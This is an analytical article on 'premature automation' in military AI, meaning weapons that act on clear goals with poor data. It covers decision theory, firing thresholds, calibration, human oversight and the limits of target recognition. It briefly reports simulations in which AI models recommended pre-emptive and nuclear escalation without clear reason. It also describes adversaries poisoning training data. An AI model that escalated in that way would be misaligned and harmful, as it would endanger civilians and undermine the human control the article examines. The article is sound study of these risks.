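# Premature automation in military AI: weapons given clear goals and authority to act on poor data

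## What premature automation means

Premature automation is the error of letting a machine act on a clear goal when its data are too poor to support the action. The term is used in the study of military artificial intelligence (AI), where the action may be firing a weapon, and comes from work by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, they argued that machines may be able to replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful, but that such situations are rare in war.

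In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a drone over ten square kilometres of farmland with one order, to destroy any armoured vehicle that appears before noon. The drone's map marks the district as empty because officials recorded an evacuation four days ago, but some families have since returned. Its recognition software was trained on photographs of armoured vehicles in open country in summer, and it is now February. A tracked tractor comes out of a tree line, crusted with snow and pulling a covered trailer. The software classifies it as a troop carrier with 94 per cent confidence, and the drone attacks. The order was clear and no component failed, but the drone acted on poor data and nobody checked the target before the strike.

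### The four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Data are what a person or machine observes or has stored about a situation. Prediction fills in missing information, which includes forecasting but also identifying a brown shape in a photograph as a truck. Judgment is deciding how good or bad each outcome would be, including which mistakes would be worse than others. Action carries out the choice and changes the world, which produces new data.

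The most important distinction here is between prediction and judgment, which Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) illustrates with the example of an umbrella. A weather model can give the probability of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying it, which no amount of weather data can determine.

Soldiers know this sequence as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American colonel John Boyd introduced. Data correspond to observing, prediction to orienting and judgment to deciding. For the drone, the camera feed and the evacuation record are data, "troop carrier, 94 per cent" is a prediction, the commander's order is a judgment and the dive is an action. Real organisations run these phases in parallel, with much feedback between them, so the loop classifies functions more than it sets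 their order. It also does not specify who or what performs each function. A passage from the pair's later work, reproduced on the website OODA Loop, allows for "organic, organizational, or technological components".

Armed forces have automated these functions one at a time. Industrial engines and guns took over much of the acting, then digital sensors and networks took over much of the observing. Machine learning is now doing the same for orienting. Goldfarb and Lindsay think judgment is different in kind, because military judgment means specifying what a force is to achieve and what it must not do, which are political and moral matters.

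However, a person can exercise judgment in advance. If a commander can define precisely when a machine should act, one human decision can govern hundreds of later situations that the commander never sees. The order in the drone's memory is a judgment of this kind. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found that, in complex environments, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether better prediction makes automated decisions possible.

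Lindsay later explained the condition for full automation using a rule of the form "if X then Y". Automation may be feasible when people can write the whole rule beforehand and have plenty of data for distinguishing X from not-X. Video games meet both requirements because they have points to maximise and millions of past games to learn from. Premature automation meets only the first. For example, everyone agrees on what to do about an armoured vehicle, but the machine cannot reliably identify one.

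### The table of data and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay set the supply of data against the difficulty of judgment in a table. Each cell holds their label and their example.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

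Logistics and administration suit machines because peacetime bureaucracy has already given them structure. An account of the research from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay worked by 2022, gives a civilian example. The mining company Rio Tinto runs self-driving trucks on routes with abundant, predictable traffic data, and people seldom need to step in unless something blocks the road. Intelligence and planning also have plenty of data, but its meaning changes with the mission, so people have to guide the software and check its output. Goldfarb and Lindsay give people the advantage in strategy and command, where the information is poor and the choices are hard.

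"Automation risk" arises when the goal is clear but the data are not good enough. Goldfarb and Lindsay worry that unreliable data will cause prediction errors and that the machine will act on them. Their example is false positives, where a system classifies harmless, civilian or friendly objects as targets. These errors could lead an autonomous weapon to fire on noncombatants or its own side.

The table is a rough sketch. Three of its examples are types of work, but "targeting error" is a mishap, so readers have to infer which military tasks belong in that cell. Goldfarb and Lindsay set no threshold at which data become too sparse. The column heading is also narrower than their text, which refers to "poor" data. A model trained on a million images still has poor data if the images show the wrong vehicles.

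The phrase "premature automation" does not appear in the 2020 paper. The newer name goes with the longer version of the argument, Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), in the journal *International Security*. *Prediction and Judgment* describes the complements of machine prediction as "quality data and clear judgment", which fits the wider reading of "sparse". "Risk" describes what may follow from the automation, while "premature" also suggests that the same automation would be sound once the data had improved. That is plausible for trucks in a mine, but data on an enemy who keeps changing vehicles and tactics may never catch up, in which case "premature" understates the problem.

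A weapon can have a clear goal that is also a bad one, and that fault is separate from acting on poor data. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a strike on 6 July 2026 in which Russian drones, guided by AI and with no link to their operators, flew at fuel canisters near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One drone went off course and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett adds that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime. On this account, the navigation failed and the targeting rule was clear but indefensible, and better data about what canisters look like would have fixed neither problem. The strike is an example of premature automation only to the extent that the drones lacked the information to tell a military fuel store from a civilian one, or to detect that people were nearby.

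### How data can be poor

The poor data may be the model's training data or the data it receives during an operation, such as the sensor feed, the map or the list of known sites. In the hypothetical case, both are poor.

Some data are missing. The drone's camera cannot see into the covered trailer, and nothing in the image shows that this information is missing. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that without data on the situation in question, nobody can rely on a machine's prediction to make a decision.

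Other data were once accurate but have gone out of date. The evacuation record was correct when an official wrote it, but false four days later. This fault is hard to catch from inside the system, because an old entry looks the same as a current one unless someone has stored the date and thought to check it. Goldfarb and Lindsay observe that data may stop being relevant when the surroundings or the mission change, and that it takes human judgment to understand when and why this has happened.

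Unrepresentative data are misleading as a collection even though each item is accurate. If a drone's model is trained on correctly captioned summer photographs but the drone flies over snow, the training data do not match the conditions of use. Engineers call this mismatch distribution shift, and ten thousand more summer photographs would not fix it. A model that learns from a skewed sample of people will likewise make skewed predictions about people, which is bias in the social sense.

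Data is mislabelled when an accurate observation is given the wrong label. An annotator might tag grain harvesters as missile launchers in training images, and a model trained on those images would learn the same error. Or a database might list a clinic as a barracks, and even a perfect image of the building would then confirm only that the weapon had found the listed building. Goldfarb and Lindsay mention that a similar problem, missing or misleading metadata (the descriptions attached to stored information), is common in intelligence reporting.

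Finally, an enemy can corrupt the data on purpose, by feeding false examples into the training process (known as poisoning) or by building decoys and disguising vehicles. Goldfarb and Lindsay say that predictions from such data will be "useless or worse". Deliberate errors can do more harm than accidental ones because the enemy looks for those that do the most damage. The problem is older than machine learning. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for automated missile defence. As Lindsay retells it in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Parnas objected that software for directing fire must build in assumptions about enemy weapons, and that an enemy who can change features of its weapons on the day of battle is likely to leave "subtle but fatal errors" in the program.

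### Weapons that act and software that advises

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition is modelled on the 2023 update of a US Defense Department directive, which Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, identify as the source of the most cited wording. They note that no definition is universally accepted, and that most writers treat autonomy as a spectrum because a machine may steer, search and fire on its own to different degrees.

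A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves approval to a person. Such systems go back to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes their role in the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). They help people observe and orient by sifting raw intelligence into a coherent picture, and decide by generating and ranking courses of action, but they do not carry out the action. The best-known current example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted targeting platform, built by Palantir. US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

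Between advice and full autonomy lie differences in who has to do something for a strike to happen:

- The machine recommends and a human approves. If the person does nothing, no weapon fires.
- The machine acts and a human may veto. If the person does nothing, the weapon fires.
- The machine acts alone. After activation the person has no part in the individual strike.

Replacing an operator's approval with a veto is a bigger change than it looks, because if the operator hesitates out of tiredness, busyness or doubt, the attack now goes ahead instead of being prevented.

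A weapon can become autonomous during its flight. Many drones carry terminal guidance, software that steers them through the last part of the flight, often after jamming has cut the radio link. If a person chose the target and the software only holds the course, the human decision still stands, though the information behind it gets older by the second. If the software is allowed to pick a different target after the link drops, the drone has become an autonomous weapon. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper urging Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, points out that lost communications are one of the best reasons for giving a weapon autonomy and also a condition in which the fragility of current models is most dangerous.

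Strictly defined, premature automation applies only to machines that act, whether alone or subject to a human veto. Software that recommends strikes may be just as wrong about a target, but a person still has to act on the recommendation, and people sometimes refuse. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 received a false computerised warning of an American missile launch. He was free to disbelieve it, and he did not pass it on because he believed it was false.

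People disagree about whether a hurried approval deserves the same credit. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that oversight in recent wars has met the requirement for a human in the loop in name only, and that institutional incentives and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) work against oversight. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this concern about speed at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

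Critics object that approving officers lack time, and also that they rely on information already selected for them. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) compares the approving officer to a prosecutor who brings a charge on evidence that a police officer has selected. The prosecutor signs the papers, but what the police officer included and left out mostly explains the charge. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options reach a commander. Unlike automation bias, in which people give the wrong weight to options they can see, the triage trap keeps the other options out of view, so even a careful and unhurried officer could approve a bad strike.

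There are still reasons to distinguish an autonomous weapon that acts on poor data from an officer who relies on software. An officer does not simply pass on what a machine recommends. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes algorithm aversion, a premature distrust of automated outputs, alongside automation bias. An officer prone to algorithm aversion will block good recommendations as well as bad ones. Wood and colleagues warn more generally that criticisms of one type of military system often do not apply to another. The remedies also differ. The weapon needs better data or less authority, while an overloaded officer may need more time or access to the evidence that the software discarded.

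Whether a strike that a person approved can count as premature automation depends on what the approval contributed to the decision. This may matter for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which a person may prove to have approved. A reasonable test is whether the person had the power to refuse and knew something about the target that did not come from the machine. If neither was true, the approval added nothing to the decision, and the machine was in effect acting on its own.

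## Theory: why a clear goal does not make up for poor data

An order to destroy armoured vehicles specifies what a drone should do with an armoured vehicle, but not how strong the evidence must be before the drone treats an object as one. A short calculation from decision theory gives the answer, which depends mostly on the data.

### The firing rule

A weapon can go wrong in two ways. It can strike a civilian or some other harmless object, at a cost L, or it can spare a true target, at a cost M. Let p be the probability that the object in view is a true target. A strike is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Striking is the better choice only if

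(1 − p)L < pM, which is the same as p > L/(L + M).

The firing threshold is L/(L + M), where L is how bad it is to strike a civilian and M is how bad it is to spare a true target. If L is nine times M, the threshold is 0.9, and if L is 99 times M, it is 0.99.

L and M are judgments, but p comes from data and prediction. By thinking hard about the mission, a commander can set the threshold exactly without changing p. Caring more about civilians raises the threshold, so the commander needs better data to meet it.

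*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives a civilian example. A bank that knows whether a card payment is genuine or fraudulent knows whether to approve it. The bank needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer, and how bad it is to let a thief through, only when it is unsure. Similarly, an order to destroy armoured vehicles and leave tractors alone covers objects that have been identified with certainty, but doesn't specify what to do about an object that might be either.

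### A worked example

Suppose a drone's software examines 1,000 objects in a district and 20 of them are true targets. The base rate, the share of true targets among all objects examined, is 2 per cent. The software detects 90 per cent of true targets and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless objects. These rates are invented, and real ones vary with conditions.

| | True targets | Harmless objects |
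|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 18 | 49 |
| **No alarm** | 2 | 931 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 |

Of the 67 alarms, 18 are correct, so an alarm has about a 27 per cent chance of marking a true target. People who hear "90 per cent detection" tend to expect a much higher figure. The figure is low because harmless objects outnumber targets by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more alarms than a high detection rate on the targets.

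When an alarm has a 27 per cent chance of being correct, striking has an expected penalty of about 6.6, and holding fire has one of 0.27. Across the district, a drone that fired on every alarm would incur a total penalty of 443 (49 wrong strikes at 9 each, plus 2 missed targets at 1 each), compared with 20 for a drone that never fired.

Even if the software found all 20 targets, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only from 27 to 29 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent with 18 correct alarms means allowing no more than 2 false ones, so the false-positive rate must fall from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Alternatively, a human reviewer could remove the errors, but would have to catch 47 of the 49 false alarms, or about 96 per cent, without rejecting any correct ones. A reviewer who also rejected half of the correct alarms would have to catch 98 per cent of the false ones. Even at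 90 per cent, letting the drone strike would be no better than holding it back, because the good done by 18 correct strikes would only equal the harm done by 2 wrong ones.

The same software could be good enough somewhere else. If a third of the objects in view were true targets, as they might be near an armoured column, its alarms would be right 90 per cent of the time. So whether automation is premature depends on the place and the moment as well as on the machine. The calculation also defines when data are too poor, which the table of data and judgment does not. For a given L and M, they are too poor when the best available prediction leaves p below the threshold.

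### When the reported confidence is wrong

The rule requires the true probability, but a weapon has only the confidence its software reports. Calibration is how closely the two match. When a well-calibrated system reports 95 per cent confidence, it is right 95 times in 100.

Suppose the drone's software assigns a confidence of 95 per cent to each of its 67 alarms. That is above the 90 per cent threshold, so the drone follows its firing rule correctly and fires every time. It strikes 49 harmless objects because the confidence figure is wrong.

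This can happen without any fault in the software. Suppose the engineers tested it on 500 images of targets and 500 images of harmless objects. With the same error rates, it would have raised 450 correct alarms and 25 wrong ones, so about 95 per cent of its alarms would have been right. That figure was accurate for the test, but it is more than three times the true rate in the district, only because targets are rarer there. Since every alarm carries the same figure, no threshold can separate the 18 correct alarms from the 49 wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would stop the drone from firing at all, which is safer but leaves it useless.

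Distribution shift makes the error rates themselves worse. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany. The model's reported confidence may not fall with its accuracy, and operators cannot be relied on to notice the mismatch during an operation.

Only someone who knew the base rate and the error rates in the field could correct the number. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, found no sign that the US Defense Department had department-wide measures of this kind. Individual programmes sometimes have excellent ones, but a commander deciding whether to authorise a large automated system cannot use them to predict how it will perform.

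### What the economic model adds

Agrawal and colleagues build a formal model around the difference between prediction and judgment. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky action, which pays either R or r, where R is better than S and r is worse. The world is in one of two states, and the decision-maker does not know which. In most models of this type the decision-maker at least knows what each action would pay in each state. Here the decision-maker has to work that out, at a cost in time and effort, and the economists call this work judgment. Before doing it, the decision-maker gives the risky action a chance v of paying R in any given state, and plays safe as long as

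vR + (1 − v)r ≤ S.

Holding fire can serve as the safe action, with S = 0. Destroying a true target has a value of 1, and striking a harmless object has a value of −9. Firing and holding fire then have equal expected value at v = 0.9. This is the same figure as the firing threshold, but v measures doubt about what is worth doing, while p measures doubt about what is there.

A commander who has settled the goal no longer doubts what is worth doing. Without any prediction, though, the commander has only the base rate to go on, and a strike on a random object in the district has an expected value of 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 9, or about −8.8. A commander with perfect judgment but no prediction would therefore hold fire. In this setting, a clear goal has no value until someone supplies data good enough to act on.

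The economists' general result is that prediction and judgment are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other, as long as judgment is not too difficult. They also distinguish how often a machine can offer a prediction from how accurate the prediction is, and find that accuracy becomes more important relative to frequency as judgment improves. Their examples are banks and radiology departments, so applying this to weapons is an inference, though a natural one. Clearer orders make the accuracy of a machine's identifications more important relative to how often it can make them.

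### Why the risk peaks when a machine may kill

The risk from a prediction is roughly the chance that it is wrong, times the chance that nobody catches the error, times the harm the error does. If the drone's software sorted crates in a depot, it would make errors just as often, but a clerk would find most of them and send the crates back. If it advised an officer, its errors could do far more harm, but the officer might stop some of them. Giving the software authority to fire means that nobody will catch an error before it acts, and discovering the mistake afterwards does not undo a killing.

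In the worked example, an alarm is wrong with probability 0.73 and a wrong strike does 9 units of harm, so with no check the expected harm per alarm is about 6.6. A reviewer who caught 80 per cent of the errors would cut that to 1.3, which is still well above the 0.27 expected from holding fire.

*AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, a 2023 paper on the website of BABL AI, also treats timing and authority as separate sources of danger. It warns that deploying AI-enabled weapons too early, or dividing authority wrongly between people and machines, can increase violations of the moral rules for both starting and fighting wars. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, likewise distinguishes how lethal a system is from how much authority it has. It notes that many critics object to letting a machine decide to kill, even if it makes no errors.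 The risk formula omits this objection because it counts only consequences.

Automation makes the arithmetic worse because copies of a model share its errors. A hundred gunners will misjudge different vehicles, but if one drone misidentifies a snow-covered tractor, every drone running the same software will probably do the same. A whole fleet may repeat the mistake before anyone learns of it. Shared errors also undermine double-checking. If a second sensor had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would produce an average of 16.2 correct alarms and 2.45 wrong ones, raising p from 27 to 87 per cent. A second copy of the same model, given the same image, would leave p at 27 per cent.

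The other feature is an enemy who can choose what the sensors see. If the enemy halves the detection rate by disguising its carriers as farm vehicles, the drone raises 9 correct alarms and still raises 49 wrong ones, so p drops to about 16 per cent. Error rates measured on a test range are therefore not fixed properties of the weapon. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that once AI becomes good at solving a given problem, a shrewd opponent will try to change the problem, which can make the old data irrelevant.

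### Harm that begins before anyone fires

Several writers see the greater danger earlier in the process, in software that only informs or advises. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* argues that when agents built on language models merge the intelligence, human judgment becomes "ineffectual and vacuous" in that part of the process, even if a person still approves the strike. War on the Rocks attributes the triage trap, in which some options never reach the commander, more to institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty than to the software.

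Bad advice can also do harm on a much larger scale than a single strike. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) argues that AI makes adversaries more likely to misread each other and escalate by accident. A 2018 paper by EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group) says the greatest risk comes from interactions between many automated systems, especially those of opposing nations, because nobody can model these interactions in advance. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that automatic retaliation could turn an accident into a war. It cites MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency system meant to detect and block cyberattacks without human involvement, which leaked documents revealed in 2014. It considers automated decisions about nuclear launches especially dangerous.

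The worked example supports part of this objection. Suppose an advisory system with the same error rates covers 10,000 objects instead of 1,000, and reviewers catch half of its mistakes. It raises 490 wrong alarms, and 245 of them end in strikes, five times as many as the autonomous drone's 49. An advisory system can therefore do more total harm than an autonomous weapon because it assesses more objects.

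However, the same advisory system would do twice as much harm again if it could fire without the reviewers. The claim that risk peaks at lethal authority holds when comparing one system with and without that authority, but it does not mean that every autonomous weapon is more dangerous than every source of advice. Automatic nuclear retaliation fits the claim, since a system that launches on a warning has lethal authority on the largest possible scale. A false warning that goes to a person is less dangerous than one that goes straight to a launcher, but it could still be the worst error any military system makes.

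### The cost of holding fire

People also die when militaries wait for better data. Kuntz illustrates this with the Fulda Gap, the lowland route through Germany where NATO expected a Soviet-led attack during the Cold War. In this scenario, the attackers are about 100 miles from the border, roughly the width of the Taiwan Strait, and NATO has no forces on the other side. Heavy units could not arrive in time. The only way to stop the invasion might be a sensor network that identifies each tank, assigns a weapon to it and launches, possibly without a human decision on each shot.

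The firing rule accounts for this through M. If sparing a target were nine times as bad as striking a harmless object, the threshold would fall to 0.1, and the drone's alarms would justify a strike even at 27 per cent. Those alarms reach the break-even point when sparing a target is about 2.7 times as bad as a wrong strike. In missile defence, it makes sense to fire on weak evidence because a needless launch usually wastes the price of an interceptor, while a missed rocket may kill people. Kuntz reports that an interceptor for Israel's Iron Dome costs between $40,000 and $60,000. An invasion route may also have a high base rate, because most of the heavy vehicles on it belong to the attacker.

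Some targets are also easier to recognise than others. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes a weapon that flies to an area and searches for only one kind of target, such as Russian tanks, using an algorithm trained on an excellent set of images of that target. Such a weapon has a narrow goal and good data, so automating it may not be premature.

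The drone should also be compared with the people who would otherwise be shooting. Suppose a gun crew detects as many targets as the drone but mistakes 10 per cent of harmless objects for targets. If the crew fires whenever it thinks it sees a target, it will make 98 wrong strikes. The drone makes 49, half as many, even though it fails the firing rule. BABL AI accepts in its paper that AI might reduce civilian casualties, and regards this as a reason to consider such weapons. The argument is sound if the crew would have fired each time. It is weaker if the crew would have waited or gone closer to look, or if cheap drones let a force search ten times as many places as its gun crews could.

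The need for speed does not remove the need to know p. Kuntz argues that the United States needs these networks urgently but cannot responsibly authorise them until it can predict their effects, so she wants faster work on measurement and testing. ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, which may be enough time to press a button but not to catch 47 wrong alarms out of 49. It also allows for urgency by exempting time-critical defensive systems, and would let commanders waive the rule.

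The objection also has a strategic version. Küsters and Conradie argue that a state which restrains itself alone accepts a disadvantage that its rivals avoid, and that ethical limits are strategically defensible only alongside international commitments that others can verify. This is a reason to seek such agreements, but it does not make a weapon better at telling a tractor from a troop carrier. A force that fires on poor predictions also wastes ammunition and hits its own side.

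Automation also might not deter an attack. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that a capability can deter only opponents who know about it. Many plans for military AI depend on secrecy and surprise, and revealing them would help an opponent prepare countermeasures. If a force automates secretly, its rival may start a war that it would have avoided had it known.

### Goals that only look clear

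Premature automation requires a clear goal, and goals in war are seldom clear. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* observes that war colleges teach officers to define goals and measures of success, but goals in practice are ambiguous, disputed and changeable. It adds that military organisations therefore fall back on measuring their own performance. Disagreements between allies, or between generals and elected leaders, make agreed goals even rarer. If this is right, the part of the table that combines clear goals with poor data might be almost empty.

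A weapon can have a clear goal even when the purpose behind it is vague, because people write precise orders for machines. "Make the district safe" is hard to program, so someone substitutes "destroy any armoured vehicle before noon". At that level, combat can look like a game of destroying enemies and preserving friends. But the clear order may serve the real purpose badly, as with the Russian drones that treated every fuel canister as a target. The value of L can also change while the drone is in the air. Striking a family's tractor does more political damage on the day ceasefire talks open than it did earlier, and a threshold set the week before does not reflect that. The mismatch between order and purpose is therefore a second source of error, which adds to the errors from poor data.

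Goldfarb and Lindsay leave decisions to people when data is poor and judgment is difficult. That combination might be worse than poor data with a clear goal, but their reasoning implies that machines will do little harm in such cases if nobody can write a rule for them to follow. A clear goal tempts people to automate even when the data is poor.

Language models have weakened this reply. Because they accept vague instructions, a headquarters can now ask a machine a strategic question without first working out a rule, which was hardly practical when Goldfarb and Lindsay drew up their table in 2020. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which AI models in simulated conflicts tended to recommend pre-emptive strikes and rapid escalation, including the use of nuclear weapons, often without a clear strategic reason. Those models are several generations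 old and were advising in a simulation, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The results do show that a machine can produce an answer when both the data and the goal are poor. If a government acted on such an answer automatically, the harm could far exceed what a single drone could do. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument concerns the combination in which automation looks most reasonable while being unsafe, which need not be the one with the worst possible outcome.

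### Why people delegate anyway

In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb showed that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when the decisions would be better with human input. Armed forces may therefore hand over decisions that machines do not make better.

Judgment takes skilled people's time, which helps to explain how this can be rational. Suppose the drone's unit fires on every alarm that its reviewer does not stop, and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. Preventing those wrong strikes, 24.5 on average, is worth about 220 in total, or 3.3 for each of the 67 alarms. If the reviewer is a skilled officer whose time on each alarm would be worth 4 elsewhere, the unit gains by dropping the review, even though the review would have made every decision better. An officer's time is worth more during a heavy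 attack, which is also when the scene is most confusing, so the pressure to delegate is strongest then.

The people who save time by dropping the review are also not the ones who bear most of the harm. If the unit counts the harm of a wrong strike as 1 when it is really 9, the review seems to be worth only 0.37 per alarm, and the unit will drop it much sooner. A force's decision to automate a task is therefore poor evidence that the machine does the task well. The force may have been short of attention, or may have given too little weight to harm to strangers.

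Looking again is often better than either firing or holding fire. Agrawal and colleagues describe how a doubtful scan leads a doctor to order an invasive examination, which is costly but settles the question. A drone might similarly circle for another ten minutes, fly lower or call for a second sensor. Each option takes time and may expose the drone, so a unit under pressure will be inclined to skip it for the same reasons it skips the review.

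### Why success in business is a poor guide to war

Machine learning works very well in many companies, but *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that this success depends on institutions that war lacks. Companies have useful data because they share technical standards, control quality and keep agreements about access. They have workable goals because law, contracts and settled habits make people's behaviour predictable. In war, no court can enforce agreements, and each side has reason to lie.

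Lindsay draws on a theory from international relations that treats the outbreak of war as a sign of bad information. Fighting is expensive, so two governments that both understood the balance of power would normally prefer a deal. When they fight, at least one of them has probably misjudged the situation. Wars therefore tend to occur where prediction has already failed.

Lindsay tests the argument against eight conditions for successful automation that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017.

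| Condition for automation | Lindsay's assessment of war |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs lead to well-defined outputs | Hundreds of factors interact |
| Large sets of digital examples exist or people can create them | Exercises supply some, but combat brings surprises |
| Goals and feedback are clear | Goals are ambiguous and disputed |
| The task needs no long reasoning from common sense or background knowledge | Command depends on both |
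| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Commanders and courts martial demand one |
| Some error is tolerable | Often true, but not in nuclear operations or hostage rescues |
| The thing to be learned changes slowly | Both sides keep adapting |
| The task needs no special dexterity or mobility | War is physically demanding |

The condition about long reasoning and broad background knowledge is a weaker barrier than it was in 2017, because language models can now handle both. The conditions about examples, feedback and change have held up better, because a more capable model does not by itself supply true facts about an enemy who is hiding them. If AI speeds up the fighting, as some hope, the situation will also change more quickly, making the old data that the AI relies on a worse guide.

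Tolerance for error is the condition most easily met in war. Commanders accept that some bombs will miss and some civilians will die. In the firing rule, this acceptance lowers L and therefore the threshold. It deserves some suspicion because it makes automation easier to justify without making any prediction more accurate.

Parnas, who resigned from the missile-defence panel, also objected that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Parnas recalled programmers flying out to navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. An autonomous weapon out of radio contact raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because nobody can reach it to repair its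 software.

Lindsay accepts that automation can work in war. Armies are institutions too, with doctrine, standard procedures and routines, and some fighting takes place within stable limits. He expects automation to work best where a task is most institutionalised, and he acknowledges that armed forces already use automated sensors, loitering munitions and armed drones. His broader prediction, that war at machine speed would always remain ten years away, looks doubtful after the high tempo of AI-assisted strikes on Iran in 2026. His argument about data has held up better, since ARI reports targeting errors in the same campaign.

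Even an accurate weapon has uncertain political effects. Lindsay lists four things that AI might change in a dispute between states: the power to win, the losses from fighting, what each side demands, and how unsure each side is about the other. AI can push these in opposite directions. For example, a state that risks machines instead of soldiers reduces its own losses, but its opponent may doubt whether it is willing to suffer and look for other ways to find out. Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack carry out more attacks on civilians. A count of wrong strikes leaves out that kind of harm, so a value of L that covers only the people near the target is likely to be too low.

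## Tests of target recognition on poor and biased data

When a weapon finds its targets by camera or radar, the probability in the firing rule comes from a classifier, a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of categories. Classifiers do well on images like the ones they were trained on. The tests below used images that differed from the training images, and accuracy fell by more than half in several tests.

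### How a classifier learns

Engineers start with thousands of images that people have labelled "troop carrier", "tractor" and so on. The program gives each image a score for every category. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly to reduce its errors, and repeats this many times. The engineers then measure accuracy on labelled images that they kept out of training.

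The Modern War Institute (2026), at the US Military Academy, compares how a recognition program learns to how a child does. At one, the child calls every truck a car, and by three can name brands and models. More examples help both the child and the program, but only up to a point. The institute adds that algorithms can look through more material than people can, but are not necessarily more accurate.

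The program can learn any pattern that separates the labels, including one in the ground behind the vehicle, and need not use the features a soldier would use. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews the evidence for this from MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles that US military researchers released in the late 1990s. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken looking down at 17 degrees and then classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Accuracy on this test has been near 99 per cent for several years.

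However, the training and test images share the same backgrounds. When Belloni and colleagues removed the background, one trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent. When they hid the vehicle and left the background, it fell to 27 per cent. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on backgrounds alone, and it scored over 40 per cent, whereas guessing among ten vehicle types would give about 10. Images without a background are unlike those the classifier was trained on, so the fall to 33 per cent probably overstates how much it relied on the background. Still, the vehicles alone contained enough information for accurate recognition, since Heiligers and Huizing reached 97.2 per cent using only the part of each image that showed the target.

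### Why confidence can stay high

Most classifiers turn their scores into confidence figures with a formula called softmax. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores for the categories, then

confidence in category i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …].

With two categories, the software's confidence depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose that on a clear summer image the hypothetical drone's software gives "troop carrier" a score of 6 and "tractor" a score of 3.25. The difference is 2.75, which gives 94 per cent confidence. Now suppose snow covers much of the vehicle and both scores fall by 3.25, to 2.75 and 0. The image contains much less evidence for either category, but the difference is unchanged, so the software still reports 94 per cent.

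The confidence figures also have to add up to 100 per cent. Unless the engineers have added a category for "none of these", an object outside the known categories will still get one of the existing labels.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines several forms of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the images change, as when engineers train a model on daytime pictures and operators use it at night. In a label shift, each category looks the same but the mix of categories changes, which is why the drone with a 2 per cent base rate raised so many false alarms. In a concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes. For example, a militia might start using a pickup truck that only farmers used to drive. Night photographs would help with the covariate shift, but no photograph of the truck can solve the concept shift, because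 the farmer's truck and the militia's look identical.

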